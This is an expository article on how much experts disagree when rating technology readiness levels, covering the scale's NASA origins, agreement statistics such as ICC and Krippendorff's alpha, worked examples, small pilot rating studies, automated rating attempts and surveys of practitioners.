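# Inter-Rater Disagreement in Expert Judgments of Technology Maturity

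## What a maturity rating is and how agreement between raters is measured

A technology readiness level (TRL) rates a technology's maturity from 1, where a scientific principle has been reported, to 9, where a system has been proven in operation. NASA devised the scale to choose technologies for spacecraft. Defense ministries, research funders and private firms now use it to decide what to fund and what to leave out of larger systems, and researchers have built similar scales for AI.

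A maturity rating is a numerical judgment. An expert reads the test reports and picks the level whose description seems to fit. Two competent engineers can read the same reports and pick different levels. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which their ratings match beyond what chance would produce. Raters can also agree closely but place a technology higher than the evidence supports, an error called optimism bias. Both problems matter to anyone who spends money based on expert ratings. They also arise in a newer setting, where experts judge what an AI model can do and whether it is safe enough to release.

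### From seven levels to nine

Héder (2017), in *From NASA to EU*, traces the maturity rating to the flight readiness review, the check made before a vehicle takes off. In 1969, NASA planners thinking about space stations wanted a similar check for technologies not yet used in a vehicle. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, NASA researcher Stanley Sadin conceived a seven-level scale in 1974, but the levels were not formally defined until 1989.

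The technology readiness scale was created partly to settle disagreements between raters. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) quotes a 1989 paper by Sadin and two colleagues on "the differing perceptions of the researchers and the mission planners" about what counted as proof of readiness. Researchers thought their work was finished, but mission planners disagreed.

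John Mankins, also at NASA, added levels 8 and 9 in the late 1980s, and the agency was using all nine by 1991. People usually date the nine-level scale to 1995 because *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) described each level in detail, with examples and a rough cost.

The scale spread beyond the space program through the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress and applied NASA's levels to weapons programs in 1999. The GAO found that the Department of Defense had been using technologies that ranged from level 2 to level 9, and that the immature ones caused most of the extra cost and delay. According to the Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023), the department endorsed the scale in 2001 and issued its first guidance in 2003. The European Space Agency adopted the scale in the mid-2000s. In 2011 an expert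 group, drawn mostly from large companies, recommended it for all research funded by the European Union, and the EU included it in the 2014–15 calls of Horizon 2020, its main research program.

Héder thinks much was lost between Sadin's version of the scale and the EU's. Sadin let the level a mission required depend on the kind of component. Electronics could fly after ground tests at level 5, while propulsion needed at least level 6 and preferably 7. The EU kept the labels but supplied no guides for most fields. Héder predicted confusion and abuse by applicants before there was much evidence, since hardly any of the EU projects bound by the scale had finished in 2017.

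### The nine levels, and the three in the middle

The table gives the substance of each level and the example that Mankins attached to it.

| TRL | What the evidence must show | Example from Mankins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A basic principle, observed and reported | How the strength of a new fiber varies with temperature |
| 2 | A concept for using the principle, still speculative | Thin-film devices made from new superconductors |
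| 3 | Analysis and laboratory experiments that prove the concept | Hydrogen brought to the state that a new propellant depends on |
| 4 | Basic parts working together in a laboratory | A control algorithm run on a bench with simulated vehicle inputs |
| 5 | Parts working in a relevant environment, with realistic supporting equipment | A new solar-cell material in a real array, inside a thermal vacuum chamber |
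| 6 | A representative model or prototype working in a relevant environment | A small-scale droplet radiator flown on the Space Shuttle |
| 7 | A prototype at or near full scale working in space | The Mars Pathfinder rover, as a trial for later small rovers |
| 8 | The actual system, complete and qualified by test | A new control algorithm loaded and tested on the Hubble telescope in orbit |
| 9 | The actual system, proven in mission operations | Small fixes in the first month or so after launch |

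Most funding decisions fall at levels 5, 6 and 7. At level 5, the technology can still be a breadboard, a rough assembly that works but does not resemble the product. It has to work in a relevant environment, meaning test conditions that reproduce the important stresses of real use. For a solar panel, this could be a vacuum chamber with a lamp in place of the sun. Level 6 requires a model or prototype that represents the eventual system and works in a relevant environment. Level 7 requires a near-full-scale prototype that works where the real system will be used.

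Records show whether a test was run, but raters must judge whether the prototype was representative enough and the environment relevant enough, and that judgment can greatly affect a project's costs. The droplet radiator in the table depends on the combined effects of weightlessness, vacuum and heat, so Mankins accepts only a test in space as relevant. By his account, a level 6 demonstration costs a fraction of a level 7 one if it can be done on the ground, and nearly as much if it cannot. A rater who accepts a ground chamber therefore saves the project roughly the price of a flight, while a stricter rater leaves the same hardware at level 5. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) has the assessment team define the acceptable test environment and recognizes that the program manager may have picked a different one.

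Raters who judge a technology identically can still report different levels if they use different versions of the scale. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published its own version for space systems in 2013. *Technology readiness level (TRL) guidelines* (2017), from ECSS, the body that writes common standards for European space agencies and industry, compares it with Mankins's 1995 version. ISO added a new level 5 for breadboards smaller than full scale, renumbered Mankins's levels 5 and 6 as 6 and 7, and dropped his level 7. It left the other levels unchanged. ESA uses the ISO definitions, while NASA kept its own. Engineers at ESA and NASA who agree on every fact about a prototype can therefore report levels one apart, in the range where one level decides the funding.

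Raters can also give different levels because they have different uses in mind. A level belongs to a technology in a particular environment at a particular time. ECSS gives the example of an item at level 9 in one application that drops as low as level 4 in another. Héder illustrates the effect of time with SHA-1, a method for fingerprinting digital messages that was sound when it came out in the 1990s but obsolete by about 2015 because computing had become so cheap. Improvements also start again from the bottom of the scale, so a proposal for a major change to the Space Shuttle's fuel cells would have been at level 1 even though the cells themselves were at level 9. A measure of agreement makes sense only if the raters are judging the same object for the same use at the same date. A study that leaves these vague will count misunderstandings as differences of opinion.

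### Who assigns a level, and what hangs on it

In US federal projects, the program manager, who leads the government team running the project, or the developer usually lists the critical technologies. These are the new or newly applied technologies on which the system depends. An assessment team, which should be independent, then reviews the evidence and assigns the levels in a formal procedure called a technology readiness assessment. But the team relies largely on evidence from the program manager and developer. ECSS also calls for raters from outside the developer's engineering team. In EU projects the level is "self-declared", according to EURAXESS, the European Commission's portal for researchers.

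Having a technology's lead rate its maturity is practical because the lead often knows it best, as Olechowski and colleagues point out. But the lead may also be fond of the technology, be competing for resources, or have put years of work into it.

The Department of Defense expects a technology to be at maturity level 4 at Milestone A, where technology development begins, level 6 at Milestone B, where development of the whole system begins, and level 7 at Milestone C, before production. For years the Milestone B expectation was backed by law, which required the deciding official to certify that the technology had worked in a relevant environment. In December 2024 Congress softened the section's heading in the U.S. Code from "certification required" to "factors to be considered". GAO advises at least level 6, and preferably 7, before product development starts. Below that, it tells managers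 to look for a mature substitute, renegotiate the requirements with the user, or keep working on the technology.

European funders use the scale to set a maximum level as well as a minimum. Many Horizon 2020 calls asked for work at levels 5 to 7, and the nanotechnology calls had projects start at level 4 or 5 and aim for 6. An applicant whose technology was already at level 6 had a reason to rate it lower. Self-interest probably raises ratings more often than it lowers them, but the direction depends on the funding rule.

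### An order without equal steps

The levels are ordered, but the scale gives no reason to think that the gaps between them are equal. ECSS states that the time or effort between levels "cannot be linearly projected along the TRL scale", and that a technology may skip levels. According to Mankins, costs rise several-fold from level 3 to 4 and again from 4 to 5, and they typically peak at level 8. Héder cites a chief scientist at Boeing who found in 2008 that most projects reach level 6 before the company has committed 10 percent of the total funds, which makes the three steps from 6 to 9 far larger, measured by funding, than the five from 1 to 6.

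Arithmetic on levels therefore needs care. A project with one technology at level 3 and another at level 7 has an average level of 5, but the level 3 technology may hold up the whole project. Several common agreement statistics still treat the levels as evenly spaced numbers, which is tolerable for checking whether raters agree but a poor basis for judging how serious a disagreement is.

### Four ways to measure agreement

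The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of technologies to which two raters give the same level. Agreement within one level also counts ratings that differ by one. With more than two raters, analysts usually average over all pairs of raters.

Neither exact agreement nor within-one agreement accounts for chance. Two people who pick at random from all nine levels will match exactly 11 percent of the time and land within one level of each other 31 percent of the time. If they know only that a technology lies somewhere from 5 to 7 and guess within that range, they will match exactly a third of the time and land within one level 78 percent of the time. A report of "78 percent within one level" can therefore describe skilled raters assessing a varied set of technologies or people guessing across a narrow range. Within-one agreement also counts a 5 and a 6 as agreeing at a gate that requires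 a 6, where that mismatch matters most.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares the spread between technologies with the spread between raters. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is none. Suppose $k$ raters each rate $n$ technologies, and write $x_{ij}$ for the level that rater $j$ gives technology $i$. Let $\bar{x}_i$ be the average for a technology, $\bar{x}_j$ the average for a rater, and $\bar{x}$ the average of everything. Three quantities do the work:

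$$MS_R = \frac{k}{n-1}\sum_i(\bar{x}_i-\bar{x})^2, \qquad MS_C = \frac{n}{k-1}\sum_j(\bar{x}_j-\bar{x})^2,$$

$$MS_E = \frac{1}{(n-1)(k-1)}\sum_{i,j}(x_{ij}-\bar{x}_i-\bar{x}_j+\bar{x})^2.$$

$MS_R$ is large when the technologies differ from one another, $MS_C$ is large when some raters run higher than others overall, and $MS_E$ picks up whatever is left. The ICC for consistency asks only whether the raters space the technologies out in the same way:

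$$ICC_{C} = \frac{MS_R-MS_E}{MS_R+(k-1)MS_E}.$$

The ICC for absolute agreement also penalizes a rater who runs high or low throughout:

$$ICC_{A} = \frac{MS_R-MS_E}{MS_R+(k-1)MS_E+\frac{k}{n}(MS_C-MS_E)}.$$

Both formulas describe the reliability of a single rater. Other versions describe the reliability of the panel's average rating and give higher values from the same data, so a reported ICC is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

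Krippendorff's alpha, after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same technology, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict, and negative when they agree less than that. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which are common because panel members seldom rate every technology. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement. The ordinal version measures the distance between two levels by how many of the pooled ratings lie between them. It is the natural choice for TRLs because it does not require the steps between levels to be equal.

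### A worked example

Rater A gives five technologies the levels 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Rater B rates each of them one level higher.

Rater B scores every technology exactly one level above rater A, so exact agreement is zero and agreement within one level is 100 percent. The five technologies average 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5, around an overall average of 5.5, so $MS_R = \frac{2}{4}(4+1+0+1+4) = 5$. Rater A averages 5 and rater B averages 6, so $MS_C = 5(0.25+0.25) = 2.5$. The constant gap between the raters leaves no residual variation, so $MS_E = 0$. The consistency ICC is $5/5 = 1.00$, and the absolute-agreement ICC is $5/(5+\frac{2}{5}\times 2.5) = 5/6$, or 0.83. Ordinal alpha is 0.82. A version of alpha that treats the levels as nine unrelated labels is −0.10, slightly worse than chance.

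Different measures of agreement give 0 percent, 100 percent, 1.00, 0.83 and −0.10 for the same pair of raters, and all five figures are correct. Raters A and B put the technologies in the same order, so a funder who only needs a ranking can use either rater's scores. A funder who requires at least level 6 will admit two technologies using A's ratings and three using B's.

The ICC also depends on which technologies are in the sample. Suppose A gives five technologies 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6, and B again rates each one level higher. The gap between the raters is the same, but the technologies differ less, so the absolute-agreement ICC falls from 0.83 to 0.38. A study that draws its examples from the whole scale will report better reliability than a review board will get, since most technologies that come before a board are in the middle of the scale.

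### Scatter and shared bias

Suppose fuller evidence would have put the five technologies at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, so rater A was right every time. Now suppose a rater C, who makes the same mistake as B, replaces A.

| | A and B | B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3–7 and 4–8 | 4–8 and 4–8 |
| Exact agreement | 0% | 100% |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Average error | half a level too high | one level too high |

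The panel has lost its only accurate member, and its agreement has become perfect.

A little algebra shows that this is no quirk of the example. Write each rating as the sum of the right level $t_i$, an error $b$ common to all the raters, a personal leaning $r_j$ and a leftover error $e_{ij}$:

$$x_{ij} = t_i + b + r_j + e_{ij}.$$

The last two terms are scatter, the differences between raters that are as often up as down, and $b$ is the shared bias. If $\sigma_t^2$, $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of the right levels, the personal leanings and the leftover errors, the consistency ICC estimates $\sigma_t^2/(\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2)$, and the absolute-agreement ICC estimates $\sigma_t^2/(\sigma_t^2+\sigma_r^2+\sigma_e^2)$. Neither includes $b$, because it shifts every rating by the same amount and so doesn't affect the variances. If the raters share an error about only some technologies,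 such as the fashionable ones, that error is included in the estimated variance between technologies and can raise the ICC.

Averaging treats the two kinds of error just as differently. With $k$ independent raters, the expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_e^2}{k}.$$

If the shared bias $b$ is one level and the scatter variance is 1, the average rating has an expected squared error of 2 with one rater, 1.25 with four, and 1.01 with a hundred. The hundredth rater barely reduces the error, because almost all of what remains is bias the raters share. If $b$ were zero, the average of the same hundred ratings would have an expected squared error of only 0.01.

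Scatter and shared bias in ratings need different remedies. Scatter comes from vague definitions and differences in background. GAO observes that scientists, program managers and systems engineers each view readiness differently, which makes results vary. Clearer criteria and larger panels help with scatter. Shared bias comes from what the raters have in common, perhaps an employer, a stake in the project, or a set of test reports that the developer selected. Adding more raters of the same kind does not reduce it. Detecting it requires information from outside the panel, such as ratings by people with no stake in the project or a record of what happened when the system flew.

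Scatter can still do harm through selection. If thirty technologies all belong at level 5, an unbiased rater might put ten at level 4, ten at level 5 and ten at level 6. A funder that requires at least level 6 would admit only the last ten, so every technology in the funded program would be one level less mature than its rating.

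## Experiments in which several people rate the same technologies

To measure how much raters disagree, researchers need several people to rate the same technologies without conferring, but they have seldom done this. In *Adaptation of the technology readiness levels for impact assessment in implementation sciences*, Salvador-Carulla, Woods and colleagues (2024) searched for studies that had used the technology readiness scale in health, medicine or social science, and included eleven. In six of them, the researchers assigned the levels themselves, and only one team tested whether its raters agreed.

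Single raters are still common. In *Decision Support System for Technology Opportunity Discovery* (2026), one co-author assigned all the levels, rating only proposed uses of a technology that had already scored well on market appeal. The team fixed the rubric beforehand and hid where each proposal came from, which guards against favoritism but cannot show how much a second rater would have disagreed. Large panels have sometimes rated only one technology. For *A Semiautomated Classification System for Producing Service Directories*, 23 experts and 68 end users judged a single software tool, and the result was level 7. An intraclass correlation (ICC) cannot be calculated from such a study because it requires differences between technologies.

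### Four raters and ten technologies

Malcolm Townes, in *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity* (2025), found no evidence that anyone had established the reliability of NASA's scale. Townes, who studies how universities license their inventions, rewrote the scale for university licensing offices. He added a level 0 for a bare idea, tightened the definitions, and gave examples for drugs, medical devices and all other technologies. Two directors of licensing offices reviewed the wording, and both called seven of the ten definitions fully clear.

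To see whether people would apply the definitions in the same way, Townes picked ten technologies from public sources and wrote a one-to-two-page summary of each, in the style that licensing offices use to advertise inventions. He altered some summaries so that the set would cover a range of maturity. He invited 22 people with experience of judging maturity. Five took part, and four rated all ten technologies. At least two weeks later, the same four rated them again after being told not to look at their first answers. Six of the 22 worked in university licensing and knew Townes, but none of them replied, so the data include no ratings from the people he wrote the scale for.

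Townes published every rating. Rater 5 stopped after four technologies.

| Technology | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | 5, 5, 9, 3, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 2 |
| 02 | 9, 6, 3, 6, 4 | 8, 6, 3, 3 |
| 03 | 5, 8, 3, 2, 3 | 4, 7, 8, 4 |
| 04 | 4, 3, 4, 9, 3 | 4, 4, 1, 6 |
| 05 | 6, 7, 5, 5 | 6, 8, 6, 7 |
| 06 | 3, 5, 8, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 1 |
| 07 | 6, 3, 3, 5 | 5, 6, 6, 5 |
| 08 | 5, 8, 4, 7 | 6, 8, 2, 7 |
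| 09 | 4, 5, 6, 9 | 3, 5, 5, 9 |
| 10 | 4, 4, 1, 6 | 4, 4, 3, 6 |

After reading the summary of Technology 01, one rater scored it 9 (ready for the market) and another scored it 2 (still speculative). For the four raters who finished, the single-rater ICC was −0.13 in round one and 0.21 in round two, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.61. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was −0.05 in round one and 0.21 in round two. By the usual convention, an alpha below 0.667 is too low to support even tentative conclusions.

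An ICC below zero means that the technologies' average ratings were closer together than random scatter would normally make them. In round one the averages ranged only from 3.75 to 6, although Townes had designed the set to vary. Simpler measures also show poor agreement. Four raters and ten technologies make 60 pairs of ratings per round. In round one, 6 pairs (10 percent) matched exactly and 17 (28 percent) were within one level, the same percentages expected if raters picked at random from the ten levels. In round two the figures rose to 23 and 43 percent.

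If a funder admitted any technology rated level 6 or above, the four raters would have disagreed in round one about whether each of the ten technologies qualified. In round two, they would have disagreed about seven.

The raters' average ratings in round one were 5.1, 5.4, 4.6 and 5.3, so nobody was markedly lenient or strict. They disagreed about which technologies were the mature ones, and correcting for each person's general leaning would have removed almost none of that disagreement. Rater 3 was erratic, moving three technologies by five levels between rounds, while rater 1 never moved any by more than one. But the disagreement was not due to rater 3 alone, since without that rater the consistency ICC is still only −0.02 in round one and 0.30 in round two.

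When the raters rated the same summaries again two weeks later, they agreed with their own earlier ratings better than with each other, with an ICC of about 0.55 compared with 0.21. They repeated the exact level 35 percent of the time. An ICC of 0.55 is low for people reading the same two pages twice, and it limits how well they could agree with anyone else. But the gap between the two ICCs suggests that part of the disagreement between raters came from lasting differences in how they read certain summaries.

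### What so small a study can show

Four volunteers are too few to establish how reliable the scale is. The round-two interval includes both no agreement and 0.61, which counts as moderate under a common guideline. Agreement may have risen between rounds because raters were learning the scale, or by chance, since the intervals for the two rounds overlap. Townes presents the work as a pilot of the method and recommends 10 to 30 properly trained raters from similar backgrounds for the real study.

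The result also may not apply to formal technology readiness assessments. Townes's raters worked alone from a short advertisement, after a brief introduction to an unfamiliar scale. A formal assessment team has test reports and time to debate the rating, and may agree far better. The pilot is closer to how a licensing office or an investor first sees an invention. For that use the result is worrying, even with the wide interval, because competent people who read the same material gave ratings up to seven levels apart.

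Townes also suggests merging the ten levels into five, arguing that fewer levels will probably increase agreement. His own data give little support to this. Converting his published ratings to the merged levels gives a consistency ICC of −0.16 in round one and 0.20 in round two, practically the same as with ten levels. Two raters who are four levels apart on the ten-level scale are still two apart on the five-level one. A redesigned form might make people read the definitions more carefully, but merging the levels does not by itself increase agreement among these raters.

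### How many raters a panel needs

If single raters are this unreliable, a panel can average their ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula, which two psychologists published in 1910, gives the reliability of the average. Let $r_1$ be the reliability of one rater, $\sigma_t^2$ the variance of the right levels and $\sigma_s^2$ the variance of the scatter. Then

$$r_1=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_s^2}.$$

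Averaging $k$ independent raters divides the scatter variance by $k$ and leaves $\sigma_t^2$ alone, so the reliability of the average is

$$r_k=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_s^2/k}=\frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1}.$$

Solving for $k$ gives the size of panel that reaches a chosen reliability:

$$k=\frac{r_k(1-r_1)}{r_1(1-r_k)}.$$

Given Townes's round-two single-rater reliability of 0.21, a panel would need about 15 raters to reach a reliability of 0.8 ($k = (0.8\times0.79)/(0.21\times0.2) \approx 15$). A panel of four would reach only about 0.52. The pilot's estimate is uncertain, so the number of raters needed is too. Three would be enough if the true single-rater reliability were 0.61, but no number would be enough if it were zero or below.

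Averaging the ratings of fifteen people reduces random scatter but not any bias they share. Townes's raters all worked from the same summaries. If one summary had omitted a failed test, they would all have tended to rate that invention too high, and the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) would not have revealed the error.

### A checklist with higher agreement

Salvador-Carulla and colleagues report a much higher figure, an ICC of 0.90. They adapted the scale for implementation research, which studies how to bring tested health and social programs into everyday use, and named their version TRL-IS. They removed the references to laboratories, distinguished more sharply between a pilot (level 6) and a real-world demonstration (level 7), and added a completion test to each level. Level 2, for example, requires that the researchers have submitted the concept for publication or presented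 it to an expert panel.

The team took six cases from ongoing studies, mostly in mental health, chosen to cover different stages. Seven people rated them first, four with experience of implementation research and three without. The ICC was 0.70 (interval 0.18 to 0.95), and the team judged that reliability this uncertain should count as poor. They used the results to improve the checklist and the case summaries. The four experienced raters and six new raters then rated the cases, and the ICC rose to 0.90 (interval 0.74 to 0.98).

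The 0.70 and 0.90 are reliabilities of the whole panel's average rating, whereas Townes reported the reliability of a single rater. The Spearman-Brown formula can convert the panel figures to single-rater reliabilities, so that the two studies can be compared.

| Study | Raters and items | ICC as reported | ICC for one rater | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Townes, round one | 4 raters, 10 technologies | −0.13 (one rater) | −0.13 | No number |
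| Townes, round two | 4 raters, 10 technologies | 0.21 (one rater) | 0.21 | 15 |
| TRL-IS, round one | 7 raters, 6 cases | 0.70 (average of 7) | 0.25 | 12 |
| TRL-IS, round two | 10 raters, 6 cases | 0.90 (average of 10) | 0.47 | 5 |

Much of the gap comes from the choice of statistic. Ten raters, each no more reliable than Townes's, would reach 0.73 as a panel. Most projects will have one person using the final checklist, and one person reaches about 0.47, which is poor under the team's own guideline.

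The rest of the difference, 0.47 against 0.21, may be real, although the intervals overlap widely. A single field is easier to rate than a mixture of drugs, devices and other technologies. The completion tests probably helped as well, since several of them depend on facts a rater can look up, such as whether a team has submitted a paper or started the approval process. This improves agreement but may make the ratings less meaningful, because filing for approval shows that someone thinks a program is ready, which is weaker evidence than a trial.

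The 0.90 is harder to interpret because the team improved the summaries between rounds, based on the first ratings, and the four experienced raters had already seen the cases. Raters who assess a new case from its original paperwork will probably agree less. Newcomers also found the checklist harder to use. Four of the five experienced people who scored its usability rated it above average, but only two of the six newcomers did. Salvador-Carulla and colleagues expect training to improve consistency.

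### Averaging dozens of experts by questionnaire

In a Finnish master's thesis, *Expert Elicitation in Technology Readiness Assessment*, Ristinen (2010) tried the large panel that the formula requires. Ristinen built a web questionnaire for an EU project that tracked nanotechnology for policymakers. The project used a five-level scale, from fundamental research to mature markets. Ristinen invited 459 researchers and company staff in three fields. Response rates were 26 percent for printed electronics, 31 percent for optical connections between chips and 18 percent for new kinds of computer memory.

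For each of four printing methods, the printed-electronics experts rated their agreement with 13 statements, each tied to a level, rather than picking a level themselves. They used a four-point scale with no neutral option, and they disagreed a good deal. One statement was that nanoimprint lithography, which stamps very fine patterns, had completed part of its fundamental research. Of 27 respondents, 22 percent agreed strongly, 44 percent agreed moderately, 26 percent disagreed moderately and 7 percent disagreed strongly. Most statements had a standard deviation between 0.8 and 1.1, and answers spread evenly over the four options would have one of about 1.1.

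Ristinen compared eight ways of combining the answers, from simple counts to models that estimate how strict each respondent is. They gave similar results, and he concluded that effort should go into collecting better answers. Each method yields a probability that a technology has reached a level, and the analyst chooses the cutoff above which the level counts as reached. This cutoff affected the results much more than the method did. The table gives the resulting level for some of the technologies, and a value below 1 means that the technology has not completed the first level.

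| Required probability | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanoimprint lithography | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Ink-jet printing | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Gravure printing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Magnetic memory (MRAM) | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Ferroelectric memory (FeRAM) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Depending on the cut-off, the same answers place ink-jet printing either nearly at the prototype level or below level 1. At a cut-off of 70 percent, the result also depends on how the answers are combined. Two settings of the method Ristinen preferred put the probability that nanoimprint lithography had reached level 1 at about 65 and about 75 percent, so it meets the cut-off under only one of them.

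Ristinen had an outside check for memory chips, because companies were already selling some of them. Fujitsu had shipped about 100 million ferroelectric devices. A cut-off of 90 percent would have put magnetic memory, which was also on sale, at level 1, so he settled on about 70 percent. This is a sensible way to set a cut-off, but it requires some technologies whose status is well known. He had no such check for the printing methods, and he warned that adjusting the cut-off case by case introduces the analyst's own bias.

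The thesis also contains some evidence of optimism. Ristinen asked the printing experts about the 13 statements and also when each method would reach each level. Their dates placed gravure printing at level 1 or very close to it, while their answers to the statements placed it far below. He found the dates slightly more optimistic overall. A larger panel would not close this gap, since the same people gave both sets of answers.

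Giving more weight to respondents who knew a technology well made the scores more extreme, by about two percentage points on average. Ristinen thought this was because people who work with a technology answer more confidently and tend to favor it. He also thought it obvious that if European funding decisions rested on the survey, many experts would answer in ways that improved their chances of funding. The shift is small, and the thesis does not separate the effect of enthusiasm from that of knowledge. Still, the experts who know most about a technology are usually the ones who work on it, so a panel chosen for expertise will tend to favor the technology too.

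### Automated ratings

Most organizations will not pay for fifteen independent raters per technology, and several researchers have tried to replace raters with software. Faidi and Olechowski (2020), in *Identifying Gaps in Automating the Assessment of Technology Readiness Levels*, tested whether the number of published documents about a technology rises with its maturity. They counted patents, scientific papers and news stories over seven years for 15 nanotechnologies that NASA had placed at levels 2, 3 and 4. The counts did not rise with the level. Level 3 technologies had far more documents than those at level 2 or 4, possibly because mature technologies have narrower names that a search misses.

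Models that assess maturity from project descriptions need expert ratings as training data. Qasim, in *Cross-Attention Fusion of Scientific Text and Project Metadata*, trained one on 18,247 projects from NASA, the EU and the US Department of Energy, but only NASA's records included a maturity level, and Qasim had to derive the others. With thousands of records, much of the scatter in such labels will average out during training, but the model will learn any bias they share. For AI systems, there is no public set of expert ratings to train on, as *RAIL* (2026) notes.

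*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) splits readiness for factory work into many yes-or-no criteria, which a language model checks against published papers. In a test, an expert marked three robot-control models without seeing the language model's answers, and the two agreed on 97 percent of 447 judgments. Chance alone would give about 87 percent agreement, because the robot-control models met few of the criteria and both raters mostly answered no. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.74. That is high compared with the human ratings above, and short factual questions may well be easier to agree on than a single overall level. But only one expert marked each robot-control model, so the test cannot show whether two experts would agree with each other as closely as the language model agreed with one.

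## What users of the scale report, and the procedures they work under

Experiments rarely explain why raters disagree, and people who rate technologies at work know more about the causes. Olechowski and colleagues interviewed 19 of these people at seven organizations: NASA, Raytheon, BP, Bombardier, John Deere, Alstom and Google. Some of the organizations had used the scale for less than two years and others for more than eight. The team sorted the complaints into 15 problems, seven about complex systems, six about planning and reviews, and two about the ratings themselves, which the interviewees found subjective and based on imprecise definitions.

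An engineering manager at John Deere said that whoever favors a technology will "interpret the TRL higher than everybody else". A BP executive asked whether three colleagues on one project would ever give all the equipment the same levels, clearly believing they would not. Such interviews show that the problem exists but not how common it is, and seven of the 19 interviewees came from BP or consulted in its industry.

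Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users*, asked a larger group which of the 15 problems mattered most. Local chapters of the International Council on Systems Engineering sent the survey to about 5,370 members, and the team also posted it online. It drew 190 responses in the summer of 2015, of which 167 were usable, and 113 people finished the ranking. Each of them saw 15 sets of five problems and picked the most and the least critical in every set. A problem's score for one person was the number of times that person picked it as most critical minus the number of times they picked it as least critical. Each problem came up five times, so scores could range from −5 to 5. The table lists seven of the 15 problems.

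| Problem | Rank | Picked as most critical | Picked as least critical | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting parts together | 1 | 237 | 30 | 1.83 |
| A changed part or environment | 3 | 188 | 41 | 1.30 |
| Maturity of the whole system | 4 | 135 | 35 | 0.88 |
| Imprecise definitions | 6 | 116 | 76 | 0.35 |
| Which parts to rate | 8 | 97 | 70 | 0.24 |
| Subjective ratings | 9 | 123 | 106 | 0.15 |
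| Displaying the ratings | 15 | 32 | 334 | −2.67 |

Subjectivity came ninth, but respondents were split on it. They picked it as the most critical problem more often than they picked imprecise definitions, but they also often picked it as the least critical. Tomaschek and colleagues warn against reading anything into the order of the middle ranks, because the scores are close and the spread is wide. The top ranks probably depend partly on who answered, since systems engineers' work is fitting parts together, and fewer than 4 percent of the members who received the survey replied. Several of the higher-ranked problems are also reasons for raters to disagree. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know how to rate a proven part in a new environment has to rely on personal judgment.

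### Why honest raters differ

Levels 5 and 6 require a relevant environment, and the Department of Defense calls environment "perhaps the most difficult characteristic to interpret". Its 2023 guidebook defines "relevant environment" in two ways. The list of terms says it simulates the most important and most stressing aspects of real use, while the hardware chapter says it represents the full range of intended uses, although analysis may replace some of the tests. A rater who uses the chapter will probably ask for more evidence than one who uses the list.

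The guidebook gives the example of a missile sensor, which engineers can test by mounting a prototype on a tower overlooking some targets. If the tower gives the right viewpoint and range, and motion is unimportant, the department thinks this test may be enough for level 5. If motion matters, the sensor may need to fly on an aircraft to reach level 5, and it normally has to fly on a prototype or stand-in missile to reach level 6. The department adds that motion almost always matters to missile guidance. Two raters can accept every measurement from the tower and still differ by a level because one of them thinks motion is unimportant for this sensor.

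Raters also disagree about whether they are judging a part or the whole. A missile's warhead can reach level 5 or 6 through ground tests, in which engineers fire it along a track on a sled or detonate it in an arena. Its fuze can reach level 6 only in flight, because it includes the mechanism that keeps the weapon safe until launch and then arms it. A rater who considers the warhead alone may therefore accept level 6 without a flight, while one who counts the fuze as part of the same technology cannot. Oil companies tend to rate every component, and one BP project had more than 500 ratings, whereas Raytheon rates only the critical technologies and reviews the list again when the design changes.

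Many organizations combine the ratings of a system's parts using the "weakest link" rule, which gives the system the level of its least mature component. A BP engineering manager described how this rule affected a blowout preventer, the assembly of valves that seals an oil well in an emergency. New outlet valves that nobody had tested under the sea were at level 3, so the whole preventer dropped to level 3, which alarmed senior management. A quick test in a pressure chamber would have raised the valves to level 5. A colleague who rated the preventer on its overall record would have given a very different answer, without either person making a factual mistake.

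The weakest-link rule also turns scatter into a downward bias. Suppose ten technologies all belong at level 6, and a rater independently gives each of them a 5, a 6 or a 7 with equal chances. The ratings are right on average, but the chance that at least one of them is a 5 is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{10}\approx 0.98.$$

The group will almost always be rated level 5. GAO recommends the rule, and for a program with 100 critical technologies it suggests groups of 10 to 12. Large groups of technologies with noisy ratings will therefore look less mature than they are, which gives a program manager another reason to keep doubtful items off the list. The main alternative is a "system readiness level", a number between 0 and 1 calculated from the levels of the parts and of the connections between them. John Deere's engineers tried it but gave up on the mathematics, which multiplies and averages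 levels as if the steps between them were equal.

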